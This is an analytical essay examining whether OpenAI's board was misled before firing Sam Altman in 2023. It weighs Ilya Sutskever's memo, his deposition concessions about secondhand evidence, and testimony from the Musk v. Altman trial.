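# Was OpenAI's 2023 Board Misled? The Sutskever Memo, Murati's Reports and the Testimony in Musk v. Altman

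## What did the board say in November 2023, and what evidence is now public?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He had his job back within five days, and people have argued ever since about whether he misled the directors.

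A board like this one knows mostly what management tells it. The three independent directors did not work at OpenAI and held no shares in it. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had not dealt with two of them often, and that he saw one of the two at the office about as often as there were board meetings (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy of released extracts). Both seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with the company's operations, though he found that hard to assess. Candor therefore requires a chief executive to give the board, truthfully and without waiting to be asked, the information it needs to oversee the company. He can fall short without lying, just by keeping quiet, and the directors may never find out unless somebody else inside the company tells them.

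### The board and its announcement

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independents voted to remove Altman. Four votes was the smallest possible majority, so all four were needed. Sutskever testified that he had been considering the removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several other directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

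OpenAI's (2023) statement that day gave one sentence of explanation. It said that after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in carrying out its duties. The directors did not say what he had concealed or misstated, or when. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, used the board's phrase about candor in her headline the same afternoon.

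The board's charge concerns what Altman told the board. It does not accuse him of misleading his executives, though much of the evidence that has come out since is about that. The word "consistently" points to repeated lapses, so neither explaining nor proving a single episode would settle the charge.

On Friday 17 November Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and Brockman lost his position as board chair. By Monday 20 November, Altman and Brockman had gone to Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI, and Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, had replaced Murati (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). Employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Sutskever also signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and he testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Most of the directors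 resigned and Altman returned on 22 November, a date given in a complaint by Elon Musk that HackerNoon reposted.

### How the removal ended up in court

Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He came to believe that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a money-making business behind his back, and he first sued in February 2024. The federal case that went to trial, Musk v. Altman, dates from 5 August 2024, according to the docket details in AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Microsoft was also a defendant.

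MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let four claims go forward in January 2026: breach of charitable trust (roughly, diverting money given for a charitable purpose), fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. AI Law Wiki's entry on the finished case lists only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars, the for-profit conversion undone, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was trying to hobble a competitor of his own company, xAI, and called the suit "baseless" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Altman argued that only the conversion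 could have raised enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

None of those claims appears to depend on whether Altman was honest with his directors in 2023. His removal entered the case partly through discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over its documents on the removal. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that he thought them relevant to Musk's challenge to the for-profit conversion, and Eslinger's *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (2025) specifies the charitable trust and fraud claims. The removal also mattered to the credibility of witnesses. Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's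 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records Gonzalez Rogers's remark in court that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". Musk's lawyers therefore had good reason to collect instances of Altman being untruthful, OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to make the board look careless, and no one in court was responsible for establishing neutrally what the directors knew.

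A deposition is sworn questioning of a witness by lawyers before trial, recorded by a court reporter and usually on video. A judge is not normally present. Lawyers can object for the record, but the witness usually answers anyway unless his own lawyer instructs him not to. Lawyers number each document they show the witness as an exhibit, but a jury can see it at trial only if the judge admits it into evidence or both sides agree to it. The Sutskever memo, the 52-page document on Altman's conduct that Sutskever sent to the independent directors, was Exhibit 19 at his deposition. Lawyers could therefore question him about it, but marking it as an exhibit did not make it public.

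The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Sutskever and the lawyers refer to by its initials without explanation, was the internal body that reviewed the risks of new models before release. It was not the board of directors. One section of the memo is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Murati and her OpenAI colleague Jason Kwon. As worded, the heading is an allegation that Altman made a false statement to an executive about safety review. Readers who confuse the DSB with the board of directors will mistake it for an allegation that he lied to the directors.

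### What is public, and in what form

| Date | Material | How much is public |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sutskever memo and Brockman memo | Quotations from the first, descriptions of the second |
| 17 November 2023 | The board's announcement | In full |
| March 2024 | WilmerHale review, the law firm's investigation of the removal | Summary only |
| 2024 and 2025 | Press accounts; an article by Toner and McCauley | Articles in full, the reporters' source material mostly not |
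| 1 October 2025 | Sutskever's deposition | Extracts |
| January 2026 | Depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and others | Extracts |
| April and May 2026 | Trial testimony | Open court, but mostly known through press reports |
| April and May 2026 | Admitted trial exhibits | In full, apart from redactions |

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several executives, including Murati and Sutskever, had questioned whether Altman suited the job. For Murati, it cited an Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao. The lawyers fought over a different press account, Keach Hagey's article in The Wall Street Journal of 28 March 2025. Musk's side wanted to play deposition testimony that quoted it. Gonzalez Rogers refused, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), because the article was hearsay, meaning a statement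 made outside court by someone who would not be there to answer questions, offered as proof of what it asserts. She did allow questions about an Economist article of 26 May 2024, since Toner and McCauley had written it themselves.

Hearsay can still be accurate, and Sutskever's deposition provides a small test of Hagey's article. He said he had not spoken to her and didn't know who had. OpenAI's lawyer then asked him about two sentences describing him. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow a change of chief executive. He disputed that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had thought they wouldn't feel strongly either way. The article was therefore right about his plan but not his expectations, which is a decent result for secondhand reporting, though two sentences are a small sample.

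Extracts of Sutskever's deposition were circulating within weeks, and *OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) discussed them by 2 November. They cover 27 pages, in four separate stretches, of a transcript that runs to at least 353. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had evidently taken Sutskever through parts of the memo earlier in the day, because OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, twice refers to pages he "reviewed with Mr. Molo earlier". The extracts omit those exchanges but include several pages of Eddy's questions about the memo, so readers see it mainly through the questions of a lawyer who was trying to weaken it. Another stretch ends just after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and bring Altman back.

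Much more came out in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages. Heath lists among them partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but none of D'Angelo. The pages filled some gaps. In October, Sutskever's lawyer had stopped him from putting a figure on his OpenAI shares, but by Heath's account the unsealed papers show that he held $4 billion of vested stock at the time of the removal. In May 2026, plaintiffs in a separate copyright case against OpenAI needed a judge's order to get the deposition transcripts of Altman, Brockman and Nadella, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). This suggests that the full transcripts were still not public.

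The trial opened in Oakland with jury selection on 27 April 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by three o'clock the same afternoon, which is how the employees' letter and Murati's texts with Nadella from the week of the removal became available. The court's rules banned recording, so anyone who was not in the courtroom and does not have the official transcript knows the testimony only through the quotations reporters chose.

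Murati testified on video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. On 7 May jurors watched recorded testimony from a former director who had voted for the removal. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the director blamed a pattern of deception by Altman. Fortune quoted Toner's testimony that there had been "no one single cause". Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman testified the next day, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quotations this short usually omit the question that prompted them, so Murati could have meant that Altman was untruthful to her, to her colleagues or to the directors. That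 distinction is central to whether the board was misled.

The jury heard almost nothing about the WilmerHale review. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the removal, but barred defense witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on the result. She reasoned that allowing this testimony would have required a mini-trial on the investigation itself. The trial therefore did not add to the 2024 public summary of the review.

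### Has anyone published the Sutskever memo?

The text of Sutskever's 52-page memo does not seem to have been released, either whole or in any long stretch. In the deposition extracts, the lawyers read out five short passages and a few section headings, and they ask about roughly a dozen of the pages. Readers of the extracts cannot inspect the screenshots that Sutskever included as evidence. At trial he confirmed that he had written the memo, but that does not mean the judge admitted it into evidence. If she had, the lawyers would have had to post it that afternoon.

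Some journalists have evidently seen more. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that draws on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz saw in the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They chose what to quote, and readers can't check their characterization against the original memos.

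Less is public about the Brockman memo, a separate document in which Sutskever criticized OpenAI's president, and it too appears to be unpublished. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) attributes it to Brockman, but Sutskever testified that he drafted it and sent it to the board. Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order that Sutskever produce the memo and described it as something the board had reviewed before the removal, MLex (2025) reported. Hixson set a deadline of 5 November 2025. The order required Sutskever to give the memo to the other side's lawyers, not to publish it, and he had offered to show it only under strict confidentiality, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*.

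Outsiders have Sutskever's sworn answers about his memo but very little of its text. None of the five passages read aloud describes a false statement to the independent directors. Only people with a copy can check whether the other forty or so pages describe one.

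## What did Sutskever's memo say, and how was it made?

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever spoke with the independent directors, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, about problems with Altman's management before he wrote anything for them. He told them that Altman lied and set his executives against one another, and they said they were concerned. After some of these talks, they asked him for screenshots to support his claims.

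Sutskever first said the request "most likely" came from D'Angelo, and a moment later that it came from either D'Angelo or all three together. He couldn't say when it was made, and the only wording he remembered was D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots.

The directors heard the accusation before they received the file of evidence, and they heard it from a colleague who thought they should fire Altman. Sutskever testified that he was "pretty careful" about what he put in the file. He may well have been, but he was making a case against Altman, and nothing in his testimony suggests that the directors also asked him to look for evidence in Altman's favor.

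Sutskever doesn't seem to have been a natural ally of Toner's. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. This makes it harder to believe that the memo came from a long-standing pact between Sutskever and Toner.

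### Compiling the memo and sending it

Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said he included them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He was relying on the evidence as a whole, so finding any one item trivial isn't enough to refute his case.

Reuters reported that Sutskever testified at trial about a year of gathering evidence. That is hard to reconcile with his deposition, where he said he collected the screenshots because the directors asked for them. He may have been keeping material all along, but it seems more likely that his answers or the reporting confused the year he spent considering Altman's removal with the much shorter time he spent compiling the evidence.

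Reuters also reported Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati was his main supplier of evidence about Altman. Her screenshots may still be genuine, but she and Sutskever chose which ones the directors would see.

Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he showed Murati the finished memo, though he had no definite memory of doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it, so nobody who might have disputed an item read it first.

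Sutskever sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley using what Musk's lawyer called "a form of a disappearing email" and OpenAI's lawyer called a disappearing link. Sutskever said he did this because he worried that the memo would leak, which he described as "a generalized concern" when pressed. He left out the rest of the board because he had been holding the discussions only with the independent directors. He didn't tell Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever said he wanted the directors to know what he had written, and that the action he thought they should take was "termination".

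The memo survived, though the message may have disappeared. At the end of the deposition, the lawyers worked out who had copies of the memo, Exhibit 19. Sutskever's lawyers kept the marked copy and said the parties had agreed to return any others within three days. They had also designated the transcript as highly confidential, for lawyers' eyes only, which partly explains why so little of the memo's text has come out.

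### What is in the 52 pages

The lawyers referred to the memo's pages by their stamped numbers. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, called page 529 "the second page in", so the memo runs from 528 to 579 if the numbering is continuous. The table uses this range to show roughly where each known item appears. It also names the person to whom Altman allegedly said something untrue, where the public material identifies one.

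| Page of the memo | Item | Who was allegedly misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening charge of lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another | Not specified |
| 2 | Altman's departure from Y Combinator, and Brockman's from Stripe | Nobody |
| 4 | "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Murati |
| 14 | "Daniela versus Mira" | Not specified |
| 14 | "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" | Nobody, as far as the quoted passage goes |
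| 21 | The episode with Jakub Pachocki | Sutskever, Pachocki or both |
| 37 | "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Nobody, judging by the heading |
| 38 and 39 | Murati's written review of Altman | Unknown |
| 43 | Texts between Brockman and Altman | Unknown |

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read the opening charge aloud as a single sentence, while Tech Brew, a technology newsletter summarizing the New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes a list with "Lying" as its first item. Neither version of this charge specifies whom Altman allegedly lied to. The other two complaints are explicitly about executives. At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that the memo linked this conduct to a loss of trust and productivity, according to Fortune. Reuters reported that he also testified that the conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe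 AGI. These are serious complaints about how Altman ran the company, and a board could reasonably dismiss a chief executive over them even if he had always been honest with the directors.

On the second page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and starting lots of new projects. YC is Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that Altman ran before he took over at OpenAI. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Tech Brew reports that Altman maintains Y Combinator never fired him. Sutskever seems to have meant the passage to show that the pattern was older than OpenAI. If Altman had also given OpenAI's directors a false account of why he left Y Combinator, that would bear on his candor, but Sutskever did not allege this in the words the lawyers read out.

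The same page has a remark about Brockman, who Sutskever understood "was essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. Murati told him that as well. The remark is odd in a memo about Altman and has no bearing on whether Altman was truthful.

The section on legal advice about the DSB starts two pages later and contains the clearest alleged lie in the public material, Altman's to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Murati later testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo. If Altman let a model bypass safety review without telling the directors, that could also be a failure of candor, but it would be a separate allegation.

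A section headed "Pitting People Against Each Other" begins on page 13. Both of its known examples involve people who had left OpenAI by 2021 to start Anthropic, so the events happened at least two years before the memo. One example, "Daniela versus Mira", refers to Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, and Mira Murati. Murati was the source for it, and the lawyers did not go into what Altman had allegedly told either woman.

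More is known about "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever complained that Altman would not take "a firm position". Eddy asked why he was blaming Altman for Amodei's efforts. Sutskever replied that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This is a complaint about indecision. The passage read aloud contains no claim that Altman let Amodei believe he agreed while assuring Brockman that he didn't, which would make it a complaint about deception.

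Pachocki was a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. The episode involving him begins on page 21 of the memo, and the next page the lawyers asked about in the extracts is page 37, so it may be the memo's longest story. Sutskever's summary of the episode accused Altman of lying, of undermining Murati and Sutskever, and of "pitting Jakub against Ilya". When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

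She then asked whether he had perceived that as lying. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questioning was "bordering on harassing the witness", and after an argument Eddy moved to another page without getting an answer. If Altman promised two people incompatible things on the same afternoon, he misled at least one of them, but "lying" is too strong if he changed his mind in between or was vague enough for each man to hear what he wanted. The dates and exact words would help settle this, and the memo may contain them.

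The retaliation section concerns Altman's alleged response to criticism from Murati. Diane Yoon, who oversaw human resources at OpenAI, had attended meetings between the two. The next two pages show a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman, which is presumably all or part of that criticism. Retaliation is different from lying, but it could have affected what the board knew, because an executive who has been punished for criticizing the boss is less likely to take bad news to the directors.

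In the released extracts, the lawyers did not read out any of the texts between Brockman and Altman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he had obtained them, then said he thought they came from Murati. It is unclear how she got a screenshot of two other people's messages.

Sutskever also listed Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, as a witness, and at several points he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. So he did not expect them to rely on the screenshots alone.

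### Does the memo accuse Altman of lying to the board?

Only two of the known items include an identifiable false statement and recipient. In the DSB section, the recipient is Murati. In the Pachocki episode, it is Pachocki, Sutskever or both. Because Sutskever was a director as well as chief scientist, the memo, read literally, alleges that Altman misled a member of the board.

I don't think this exchange is much evidence that Altman misled the board. Sutskever said that Altman told him and a researcher who was not a director conflicting things about how the company would be run. That sounds like a chief executive dealing with two senior scientists about their work. The board's announcement was about Altman's "communications with the board", and Sutskever did not describe the exchange that way in the released testimony. Someone who thinks a chief executive owes a director the truth in every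 conversation will still count it as misleading the board.

The memo alleges few lies to the board, but this helps Altman less than it may seem. Sutskever built the memo largely from screenshots from Murati, an executive, so it covers what executives saw. The independent directors already knew what Altman had told them but lacked an inside account to compare it with. Even a memo made up entirely of episodes among executives could have shown them that something Altman had told them was false, without Sutskever realizing it. Finding out whether that happened would require comparing the memo with the directors' recollections and the board's minutes.

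Toner's testimony suggests that the directors were working from more than the memo. In remarks quoted by Fortune, she said the "pattern of behavior" behind the removal related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever did not include resistance to oversight in his opening charge, but Toner and the other directors would have seen it for themselves.

Outsiders know nothing about part of the memo. In the released extracts, the lawyers did not ask about any of the last nine pages, and almost as little is known about the long stretch after the start of the Pachocki story. Farrow and Marantz's article, which several outlets have described, contains more about Sutskever's memos than anything else published.

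Tech Brew's summary comes closest to filling the gap. It describes the directors who tried to oust Altman as acting on allegations that he had misrepresented facts and "deceived them about safety protocols". If Sutskever made that allegation in his memo, it must be in the unseen pages. But Tech Brew does not attribute it to a particular document or give an example, and the directors could have reached that view from their own dealings with Altman. The summary is a reason to want the full text, but it is not evidence of what the text contains.

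Semafor reports that some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman "could not be trusted" in a job with such consequences for humanity. Their reading concerns trust, which is broader than candor toward the board. A director could conclude from the DSB section alone that if Altman would mislead his chief technology officer about a safety review, he would mislead anyone. That is a sensible inference about a chief executive, but it concerns what he might do.

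Amodei reached a similar conclusion in the more than 200 pages of notes he took while at OpenAI. Tech Brew quotes him as writing that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He left years before Sutskever compiled the memo, so his notes give some support to the idea of a long-running pattern, but they can't confirm what Altman allegedly told Murati or Pachocki in 2023. Amodei was also a party to one of the quarrels Sutskever described, and he now runs a competitor.

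In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow described "a steady accumulation of smaller betrayals" and did not claim that the material contained one decisive lie. He said people could decide for themselves whether the complaints were as urgent as the directors had felt. In his view, the directors had a subtle argument that small betrayals matter more at a company building this kind of technology, but they failed to make it in public. Investors who heard only about a lack of candor went looking for embezzlement or sex crimes. Farrow's interviewer said that people in Silicon Valley call the documents "the Ilya memos" and pass them around without discussing them.

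Farrow's description fits what is visible in the deposition, where there are many episodes, most of them modest in size and most involving colleagues. He had read far more of the material than the public has and didn't point to a single devastating item, which is mild evidence that there isn't one.

### The Brockman memo

The memo about Brockman presumably went to the same three people as the one about Altman, since Brockman chaired the board and Sutskever was keeping this from Altman. Molo asked whether a copy still existed. Sutskever said "various lawyers" had one, including his own, and Agnolucci instructed him not to reveal anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else had one.

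The two sides were still arguing about the memo when the deposition ended. Molo said he had learned only that day that Sutskever had the memo, and that he would hold the deposition open until he got it. Agnolucci replied that press reports and one of Molo's own exhibits had mentioned the memo, and that Musk's lawyers had never asked for it.

Magistrate Judge Hixson sided with Musk in mid-October 2025. In a passage quoted by MLex, he wrote that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy was available until they heard of one at the deposition. He found the memo relevant and also ordered Sutskever to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI.

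Sutskever resisted both parts of the order. He called the order "clearly erroneous" and argued that the memo was confidential and outside the agreed scope of the subpoena, according to Calcalist. Musk's lawyers said they needed the memo to understand the board's deliberations, and asked Hixson to start contempt proceedings. Hixson declined because his first order had not set a firm deadline, and he then set one. Gonzalez Rogers upheld Hixson's decision, finding nothing in it contrary to law, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

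The judges had to decide only whether Musk's lawyers could have the Brockman memo, and none of these rulings reveals what Sutskever accused Brockman of. The Stripe remark and the texts in the Altman memo suggest that his complaints about the two men overlapped. If he also accused Brockman of keeping things from the other directors, the Brockman memo could be more relevant to the board's charge than most of what is known of the Altman memo.

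## What did Sutskever concede under oath?

Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, turned to the memo late in the day on 1 October 2025, after Sutskever's lawyer had warned that he would not stay beyond seven hours. She asked Sutskever how he knew each item in it, and his answers weakened the memo a good deal. In the released pages of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, she offers no evidence that anything in the memo is false.

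She first asked whether the removal process had been correct. Sutskever said it "was rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience "in board matters". He talked about the board as though he had watched it from outside, but he cast one of the four votes and helped start the removal. Toner testified that one starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns, according to AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

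### From Lightcap to the directors

Eddy then went through the memo roughly in page order, beginning with the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out. Lightcap had told this to Murati, who told Sutskever. Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap or tried to verify the claim with him, and he agreed that he had heard it only from Murati.

By the time the claim reached the directors, it had passed through three people.

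| Person | What this person knew directly | What this person took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcap | Unclear, because nobody asks in the released pages how he knew | Possibly the whole story |
| Murati | That Lightcap told her the story | That Lightcap was right |
| Sutskever | That Murati told him the story | That she repeated it accurately and Lightcap was right |
| Independent directors | That Sutskever wrote it down | That Sutskever, Murati and Lightcap all had it right |

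One phone call to Lightcap would have tested whether he had said it and how he knew. If he had seen Altman's departure himself, the directors would have gained a witness. If he was repeating gossip, Sutskever could have cut the passage. The claim could also have become stronger as people repeated it. Lightcap might have said that some people were glad to see Altman go, and two conversations later that could have become "pushed out." To establish why Altman left, somebody would still have needed to ask the people who were running Y Combinator at the time.

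In Sutskever's defense, he does not seem to have hidden the chain. When Eddy brought up Lightcap's conversation with Murati, she added, "that's what this text says", so the memo apparently named Lightcap, and the directors could have called him.

Sutskever could have checked the claim that Stripe had more or less fired Brockman even more easily, by asking Brockman, who worked at OpenAI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes Brockman's testimony that the two had been "joined at the hip", but Sutskever never asked him. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." When she pressed him, he said he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

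Sutskever could have said that asking Brockman about an old job might have alerted Altman to the discussions. Brockman was close to Altman, and Sutskever was afraid that Altman would shut the discussions down if he heard of them. Instead, Sutskever gave an answer that made him look careless, which is a small reason to think he was answering honestly.

### The safety review

The next item was Altman's alleged lie to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the DSB. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. When Eddy asked whether he knew if Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever replied that he got this from Murati and believed it. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there, though at the time he thought he did. "In hindsight,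 I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

This is probably his most serious concession, because Sutskever had sent three directors an accusation about a safety review without knowing whether the review took place. Strictly, the accusation depends on what Altman told Murati and what Kwon really thought, not on whether there was a review, since Altman could have misreported Kwon's opinion about a model that the DSB went on to review anyway. Murati could vouch for the conversation with Altman, but Kwon was the best witness to his own opinion, and he worked at the same company. He might have supplied an innocent explanation, such as an offhand remark that Altman took for approval. Murati has since given her own sworn account of what Altman told her, as Harrison Dupré reports, so this item no longer rests on Sutskever's word.

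Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". She asked if relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, and he stopped short of saying so. He thought such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

As far as Sutskever knew, little investigation followed. He never discussed with the other directors the interviews his memo suggested, and he didn't know whether they had talked to McGrew or Ryder. To his knowledge, nobody on the board spoke to Welinder. He hadn't spoken to Yoon either, although she could have given a third party's account of Altman's meetings with Murati. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to any of the people he named, Sutskever again said it hadn't occurred to him.

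Sutskever's remark about secondhand knowledge is a fair standard for judging the memo. It was reasonable as a list of leads for the directors to follow up, and the names in it suggest that he partly meant it that way, but it was poor as a finished investigation. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that the board relied on the memo "in part" when it voted, so how much the missing phone calls matter depends on what other information the directors had.

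### Did he take the charge back?

Sutskever conceded that he hadn't checked what Murati told him, but he did not concede that she was wrong. People who think the board treated Altman unfairly can cite this testimony in support, and some of it deserves attention, but it gives no reason to believe that the memo's allegations were false.

Eddy could have confronted him with a denial from Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon, but the released pages contain none. OpenAI's lawyers were presumably better placed than Musk's to find out what Lightcap and Kwon remembered, so the absence is some evidence that no denials exist. It is weak evidence, because a lawyer who has just got a witness to admit he made no calls has little reason to start an argument about what the calls would have turned up.

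His "no" about changed views is easy to overinterpret in the other direction. Eddy asked the question right after asking whether Altman had wanted GPT-4 Turbo reviewed, so the answer most naturally refers to that episode. Earlier in the day, Musk's lawyer, Molo, had asked whether the memo's opening charge was clearly Sutskever's view "at the time", and Sutskever agreed. Nobody in the released pages asks whether he still thinks Altman habitually lies.

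The concessions most weaken the memo's attempt to show a pattern through many small pieces of evidence. That approach works best when the pieces come from people who haven't compared notes. Ten complaints from one colleague are much weaker evidence of a pattern than ten from different colleagues, because if she misread Altman or resented him, her mistake or bias could affect all ten. Screenshots partly avoid this problem, since a message Altman wrote shows his words no matter who forwarded it, although the person forwarding it can leave out the messages before and after. The Y Combinator and Stripe stories don't avoid it, because as far as the testimony shows, they were things Murati said.

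Sutskever knew some of the memo's contents firsthand. In the Pachocki episode, Altman told him how the company would be run, and he was a party to the older quarrel with Dario Amodei. But he admitted to Eddy that he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of Amodei's conditions, which he nevertheless considered unfair. His firsthand knowledge was mostly of how Altman had treated him. The allegation about safety review, which would probably worry an outsider more, came from Murati.

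### A year of considering it

Toward the end, Eddy asked about the year or more in which Sutskever had considered removing Altman. Sutskever wouldn't call it planning, because the removal wasn't feasible until the board changed.

Reuters reported that Sutskever gathered evidence for a year, which is probably the same year he spent thinking about taking action. In its next sentence, Reuters reported that he had been thinking about taking action for at least a year. Bloomberg Government also reported that he thought about his concerns for a year, but didn't mention a year of gathering evidence. Sutskever couldn't remember when the directors asked him for screenshots, so his testimony doesn't establish how long he spent gathering evidence.

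If Sutskever had spent the whole year building a case, rather than just considering it, his failure to check with Lightcap or Kwon would be very hard to excuse. It is easier to understand if he was answering a request in a hurry and in secret.

Sutskever's year of considering the removal still counts against his reliability. Someone who has wanted his boss gone for that long will tend to believe stories that fit, and Sutskever has said that he fully believed Murati's. He had been considering the removal since the autumn of 2022 at the latest, and GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, so the alleged lie about its DSB safety review can't have been what first turned him against Altman.

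Sutskever's wait for a board majority that wasn't friendly with Altman sounds like plotting to Altman's supporters. But a sincere director would also have waited if he believed that the chief executive was dishonest and that the chief executive's friends controlled the board, since an early vote would have failed and exposed him. We can't tell from the wait whether Sutskever was plotting or sincere. It does help explain how he could wait a year and then complain that the process was rushed. When the majority finally came, it had no votes to spare, which would have been a strong reason to move fast, though Sutskever himself blamed inexperience.

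### Why he changed sides

On a Friday, the board voted to remove Altman. By Monday morning, Sutskever had publicly said that he "deeply regrets" his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Later that week, he voted to bring Altman back.

An answer he gave Eddy in the deposition explains part of this. He recalled a meeting after the removal at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He was also unhappy about a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic.

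At trial, Sutskever explained more fully why he had supported Altman's reinstatement. He testified that "had I not done this, the company would have been destroyed", and that he felt it was "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Quoted alone, "a Hail Mary" could easily be mistaken for a description of the firing, which would make the firing sound like a reckless gamble.

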